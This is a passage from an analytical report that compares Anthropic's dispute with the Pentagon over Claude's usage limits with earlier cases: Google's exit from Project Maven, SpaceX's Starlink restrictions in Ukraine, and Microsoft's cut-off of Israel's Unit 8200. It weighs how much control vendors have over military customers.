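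The government has also appealed Lin's temporary injunction of March. The appeals court for the western states had put that case on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Either dispute could reach the Supreme Court, and the exclusion stays in force in the meantime. If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon will lose its last formal measure against Anthropic, but it could still buy AI from other companies.

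## Earlier refusals by Google, SpaceX and Microsoft

Other American technology companies limited military customers before Anthropic did. In 2018 Google decided to leave a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. SpaceX withheld satellite internet from some Ukrainian operations in 2022, and Microsoft cut an Israeli intelligence unit off from some of its cloud services in 2025. No government blacklisted any of the three companies, though some of their customers could have found another supplier much more easily than others.

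| | Google, 2018 | SpaceX, 2022 | Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it refuse? | To renew a contract for analysing drone footage | Coverage for some Ukrainian attacks | Cloud storage and AI for mass surveillance |
| Could the customer switch? | Yes, with nine months' notice | No | Apparently, at least in large part |
| What did the government do? | The Pentagon used other contractors | The Pentagon bought Starlink service for Ukraine | Israeli defence units moved much of their cloud work elsewhere |
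| What happened to the company? | It later dropped its limits and returned | It gained a Pentagon contract | It lost some defence business |

### Google and Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. Its software helped Pentagon analysts detect and identify possible targets in drone images. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, was trying to enter the government market, where Google competed with Amazon, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

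Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's Project Maven contract in March 2018. Employees objected that the work clashed with the company's stated principle of doing no harm, and that AI was too new to use where mistakes could kill. More than 4,600 of them signed a petition to cancel the contract and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. Executives answered that the tools were non-offensive and would help save lives.

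Fortune (2018) reported that in April Greene told staff she was sorry Google had signed the contract before it had ethical guidelines for such work. She promised that Google would take on no similar work until it had them. A senior defence official had described Maven as a "pathfinder" that could lead to further work, so Google was risking more than one contract.

On 1 June Greene announced that Google would finish the contract but not renew it. Reports differ on what else she ruled out. The Intercept (2018) wrote that Google had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts. But BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) described an email to the petition's signatories that quoted her as saying Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". Both reports can be true if "similar" meant close copies of Maven, which would have left Google free to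 sell the Pentagon most other things.

Google left Project Maven altogether, including the parts its executives considered harmless, whereas Anthropic later offered to keep supplying Claude for all but two uses. Google's departure was less disruptive, however, because it kept working until the contract expired in March 2019. That gave the Pentagon nine months to find other contractors, compared with the six months it allowed itself to remove Claude.

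Google's employees kept their company out of this work, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, of which Palantir became the best known. By 2026 Palantir's Maven Smart System did much more than find objects in video. It was suggesting and ranking targets in the war with Iran.

Maven is therefore a good example of competitors replacing a company that refuses. The Pentagon did not designate Google a supply chain risk, although the 2011 law that Hegseth later used against Anthropic already existed. The Pentagon had less reason to retaliate in 2018, since Maven was an early project and the military did not yet depend on Google's software in a war.

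#### Google drops its pledge

Later in 2018, Google published the principles Greene had promised. It pledged not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights, according to the privacy group EPIC in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025). Love, Solon and Alba reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025) that by February 2025 Google had removed the passage listing such work, which was headed "AI applications we will not pursue".

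Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new principles in a blog post on 4 February. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI within an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", as Fortune (2025) reported. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) also quotes their view that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google applied this rivalry argument to itself without any public threat from the government.

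The argument is an incomplete reason for dropping the pledge. Democracies could lead in AI while one large company stayed out of weapons, especially if other companies were willing to make them. Google also had a commercial motive, since the pledge kept it out of part of a growing market in which Anthropic was already selling. Competition between firms may have contributed as much to the pledge's removal as competition between states did.

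The change brought Google closer to the military. Google received one of the Pentagon's AI agreements in July 2025 and agreed to classified work in April 2026. Staff protested again, but they had much less leverage than in 2018, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

In February 2026, Emil Michael called the dispute with Anthropic "a similar moment" to Google's in 2018, according to Breaking Defense, and hoped that Anthropic would likewise drop its restrictions and keep working with the military. The comparison weakens the case for blacklisting Anthropic, a policy he then helped to carry out, because Google came back without being blacklisted. Google's return took almost seven years, and a defence official may not want to wait that long for a company with a leading model. But the Pentagon still had Maven in the meantime, and nine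 months of blacklisting had not brought Anthropic back by December 2026.

Google's reversal also shows the risk of relying on companies to restrain the military. The employees won a public promise, but Google had written it and could withdraw it without asking anyone. Anthropic's two limits were at least terms in a contract the Pentagon had signed.

### SpaceX and Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Early in Russia's 2022 full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack that Western officials blame on Russia disrupted another satellite operator. Starlink replaced the lost service, and Ukrainian troops came to rely on it to communicate, fly drones and aim artillery. SpaceX provided the first terminals, and donors including Poland, Germany and the United States sent more.

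Reporters have described three limits that SpaceX put on Ukraine's use of Starlink. SpaceX or Musk has confirmed two of them but disputes the most serious, a reported shutdown near the front line in late September 2022.

#### The reported shutdown at Kherson

Reuters described the shutdown in an investigation that The Asian Age reprinted as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Ukraine was trying to recapture Kherson, a region north of the Black Sea. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk instructed a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson and part of Donetsk. "We have to do this," Nicolls told colleagues, according to one of them. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

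Ukrainian soldiers panicked when they lost their connections. Drones watching Russian forces went dark, and long-range artillery units struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav "stalled entirely". Ukraine later took both Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the shutdown delayed the advance but did not stop it.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not say what was wrong with it. Musk had written in March 2025, before the report came out, "We would never do such a thing." The outage seems well established, because four people on the Ukrainian side described its effects and others told Reuters that Ukrainian officials had phoned the Pentagon to ask what was happening. The claim that Musk ordered it is based on three unnamed people whose accounts agree.

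Musk's reason is less certain. The three people believed he feared that Ukrainian advances could provoke a Russian nuclear strike. Some senior American officials shared this fear, so the decision may have been close to Washington's thinking. But US officials had also worked to secure Starlink for Ukraine, and the shutdown surprised some of them. Reuters could not establish how long it lasted.

#### Crimea and the limits on drones

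Walter Isaacson had described a different incident in his 2023 biography of Musk. He wrote that Musk ordered Starlink to disable coverage in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

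Even by Musk's own account, he refused a military use because of what he thought the attack might lead to. Ukrainians criticised him for it, and SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) takes its title from one of their complaints. But declining to extend a service is much less drastic than cutting it off while soldiers rely on it, so the correction matters when judging how Musk used his power.

SpaceX has confirmed that it limited drone attacks. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in February 2023 that "our intent was never to have them use it for offensive purposes". She said there were things the company could do to prevent that, "and have done", but gave no details. Reuters could not determine whether the Kherson shutdown was one of these measures.

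#### A service its owner can switch off

SpaceX could enforce its wishes because Starlink, a communications service, depends continuously on the company's satellites. Someone at its California offices can end coverage in an area within minutes, and soldiers in that area can do nothing about it. Anthropic had no such power over Claude, because a model already installed on a customer's own network keeps running without its developer. A vendor that runs its model on its own cloud, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon, has less control than SpaceX but more than Anthropic had.

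Ukraine had no comparable alternative to SpaceX. Reuters described Starlink's connectivity as unrivalled, and by September 2023 SpaceX had more than 4,000 satellites in orbit. Ukraine kept acquiring Starlink terminals after the outage and Shotwell's remarks, presumably because an unreliable connection was better than none. It had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025.

The Russian army also depended on Starlink, but had to get its terminals through unofficial channels. From 2024 a shop in the occupied city of Kreminna sold them to soldiers. In February 2026 SpaceX limited service to devices on a list approved by Ukraine's defence ministry and shut off the terminals the Russians were using. "That's it, basically no one has internet at all," a Russian soldier said in a message quoted in *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*.

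The ability to switch Starlink off therefore helped Ukraine in 2026, but it reportedly harmed Ukraine in 2022, when, according to Reuters, Musk alone decided to use it near Kherson. A customer may want its supplier to have this ability if the customer decides when it is used.

#### The Pentagon becomes a customer

The Pentagon responded by buying Starlink service, and it did not designate SpaceX a supply chain risk. Private donations and a contract with an American foreign aid agency had helped pay for Starlink in Ukraine since 2022. In June 2023, as SBS noted, the Pentagon said it was buying the service for Ukraine under its own contract.

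A designation would have made little sense, because excluding the only capable supplier would have cut off service to Ukraine's army, as officials feared Musk might do. A contract let the Pentagon bargain over where and when the service had to work, which it could not expect to do with a donor. But the contract would protect Ukraine only if it included guarantees on these points and SpaceX honoured them.

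By 2025, contracts had still not removed the worry that Musk could cut off SpaceX's services. The US government had about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX when Musk quarrelled with Trump over a spending bill. Trump threatened to end the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then took it back. NASA's lawyers felt they had to explore whether his threat counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, told Reuters that the government needed "some contractual assurances" that Musk would not cut off its services.

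A government can reduce this kind of dependence by encouraging other suppliers. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Musk hinted after Trump returned to office that he might disable Starlink in Ukraine, but began denying it again once Ukraine and its allies started looking for alternatives. Their search gave Musk a reason to reassure a customer that was thinking of leaving, even if no replacement was ready, though the timing does not prove that it changed his mind.

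Starlink is the clearest case of a real vendor veto, and it justifies much of officials' alarm about private control of military technology. If Reuters's account is right, Elon Musk's order stalled part of an offensive, with no vote, court or commander to overrule him. If that happened, the Pentagon's choices in 2026 look odd. It blacklisted Anthropic for a veto that the company could not exercise, then turned to xAI, another of Musk's companies and the first to accept "all lawful uses" on the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI's contract terms may prevent a repeat, though, and a model on the Pentagon's own network would be harder to interfere with than a satellite service.

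### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's main electronic intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to America's National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two partners reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The partners' account in +972 Magazine, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, is based on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked company documents.

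Before the project, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it had classed as suspects. With Azure it aimed to store "a million calls an hour", whether or not it suspected the callers. An officer who served under the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, described Sariel's approach as "tracking everyone, all the time". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though outsiders could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

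Three intelligence sources said that the army used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that it saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. But one officer said that when soldiers wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse".

Sariel had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 to discuss moving the unit's data to Azure. Microsoft said that Nadella attended for only ten minutes and that the company had not known about any surveillance of civilians. Another source thought staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could have guessed about the surveillance, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

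#### How Microsoft found out

Microsoft's standard terms already forbade using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but it was difficult to know whether a customer obeyed them. In May 2025, after reports and staff protests, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

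After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Its investigators examined Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents. They did not open the ministry's files, because the company promises customers privacy. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that the investigators had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which used sources with information that Microsoft could not access.

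The Israeli army had said in August that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data, a statement that is hard to reconcile with Smith's findings.

A usage restriction can thus be clear and still have no effect for years. Microsoft enforced its ban only because people with inside knowledge spoke to journalists and someone leaked documents. Such leaks are even less likely from a classified American network, where a source would risk prison, so a vendor there has to rely mainly on its customer's honesty.

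#### What Microsoft cut off

Smith said that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He did not name Unit 8200, but Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that the unit had broken the company's terms. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith wrote, adding that, like any company, it decides what to offer its customers.

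The cut-off was narrow. Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel and remained an important supplier to the rest of the army, according to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025). Microsoft's limit resembled Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans but covered civilians anywhere. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could enforce its limit itself by switching the services off.

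Such a limit has no obvious stopping point. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, asked whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme should also worry about the same agency using Word, Excel or Windows. An analyst might write up intercepted calls in Word, but Word does not make it possible to store the calls of a whole population. A company can reasonably limit the services a programme could not easily run without, though it should tell customers in advance which services those are.

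#### Where the work went

Microsoft acted 50 days after the report appeared, and by then the unit had apparently moved its archive. The Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes before a hasty transfer after publication, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, but this remains unconfirmed because neither Amazon nor the Israeli army answered questions about it.

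Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data, and that its capabilities were unharmed, though the officials had every reason to say so. Israel Hayom reported that, besides storage, Azure had provided real-time processing and advanced tools for recognising patterns and identifying targets, and that changing providers would take time. The unit may therefore have temporarily lost some of its ability to analyse its recordings, even if it kept all of them.

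Unit 8200 also had options besides another cloud company. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers and processors would have cost significantly less than moving the data to Microsoft, though others said the archive was too large for the army's servers alone. Microsoft's refusal may have made the surveillance slower or more expensive, but no evidence has emerged that the refusal ended it. A transfer to Amazon would change very little for the Palestinians whose calls the unit records.

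Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (May 2026) reports estimates that other Israeli defence units had also moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google in the preceding months. Microsoft kept mainly simple applications such as office software. These estimates cover computing in general, so they do not confirm where the surveillance archive went, but they show that the defence ministry had willing suppliers.

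#### What Israel did, and what it cost Microsoft

The Israeli government responded mostly as a customer would, which is roughly what opponents of pressure recommend. The defence ministry moved business to other vendors and, according to Globes, still wanted to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. But Israel had less power to punish Microsoft than Washington has to punish Anthropic, and the ministry still needed Windows and Office, so it may have shown restraint out of necessity.

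Microsoft lost revenue, but not much for one of the world's largest companies. In 2023 it had estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. It lost at least part of that, along with some of its other defence business. An Israeli contract of this size matters far more to a local sales office than to the company as a whole.

Microsoft sent investigators to Israel in 2026 to find out whether its managers there had been open about how the ministry used its products. The head of the Israeli office, Alon Haimovich, left in May, as did several other managers. Globes reported that Microsoft France would run the office temporarily, but company sources in Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* denied this.

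Microsoft had reasons to act besides principle. Employees had interrupted Nadella's speech at a company conference, and protesters later occupied Smith's office. In July 2025, 60 investors asked the company to review how it dealt with customers who misuse AI. Globes and Ynet stressed the legal risk in Europe, where much of the data was stored. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

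In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). The company tightened its controls anyway when it finished the inquiry in June 2026. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, reported that it would change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. It also planned more ways for staff to raise concerns, including anonymously, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use*.

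Microsoft's rivals faced less scrutiny of this kind. The digital rights group EFF asked for information about the companies' work for Israel and said Amazon "failed to even acknowledge our request". A company that investigates a customer and publishes its findings can lose business to one that stays silent, which gives other companies little reason to investigate.

Israel had also protected itself against refusals in advance. In 2021 it awarded Amazon and Google a large government cloud contract, Nimbus, which Microsoft had failed to win. They agreed to keep the data in Israel, out of reach of foreign regulators. Globes reported that their agreements were also believed to let the government collect data more freely and to make it hard for either company to cancel unilaterally. If so, Israel got much of what the Pentagon later demanded from Anthropic by choosing suppliers who would agree to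 it.

Berger expected more governments to become cautious after Microsoft's decision. If companies often cut off security agencies, he wrote, the agencies may avoid relying on private firms, particularly foreign ones. American companies sell cloud services and AI to many allied armies, so they could lose some of that business even if their own government punished no one. Berger suggested that Congress could consider whether the US government should have a say in decisions like Microsoft's, but warned that Congress might limit companies too hastily.
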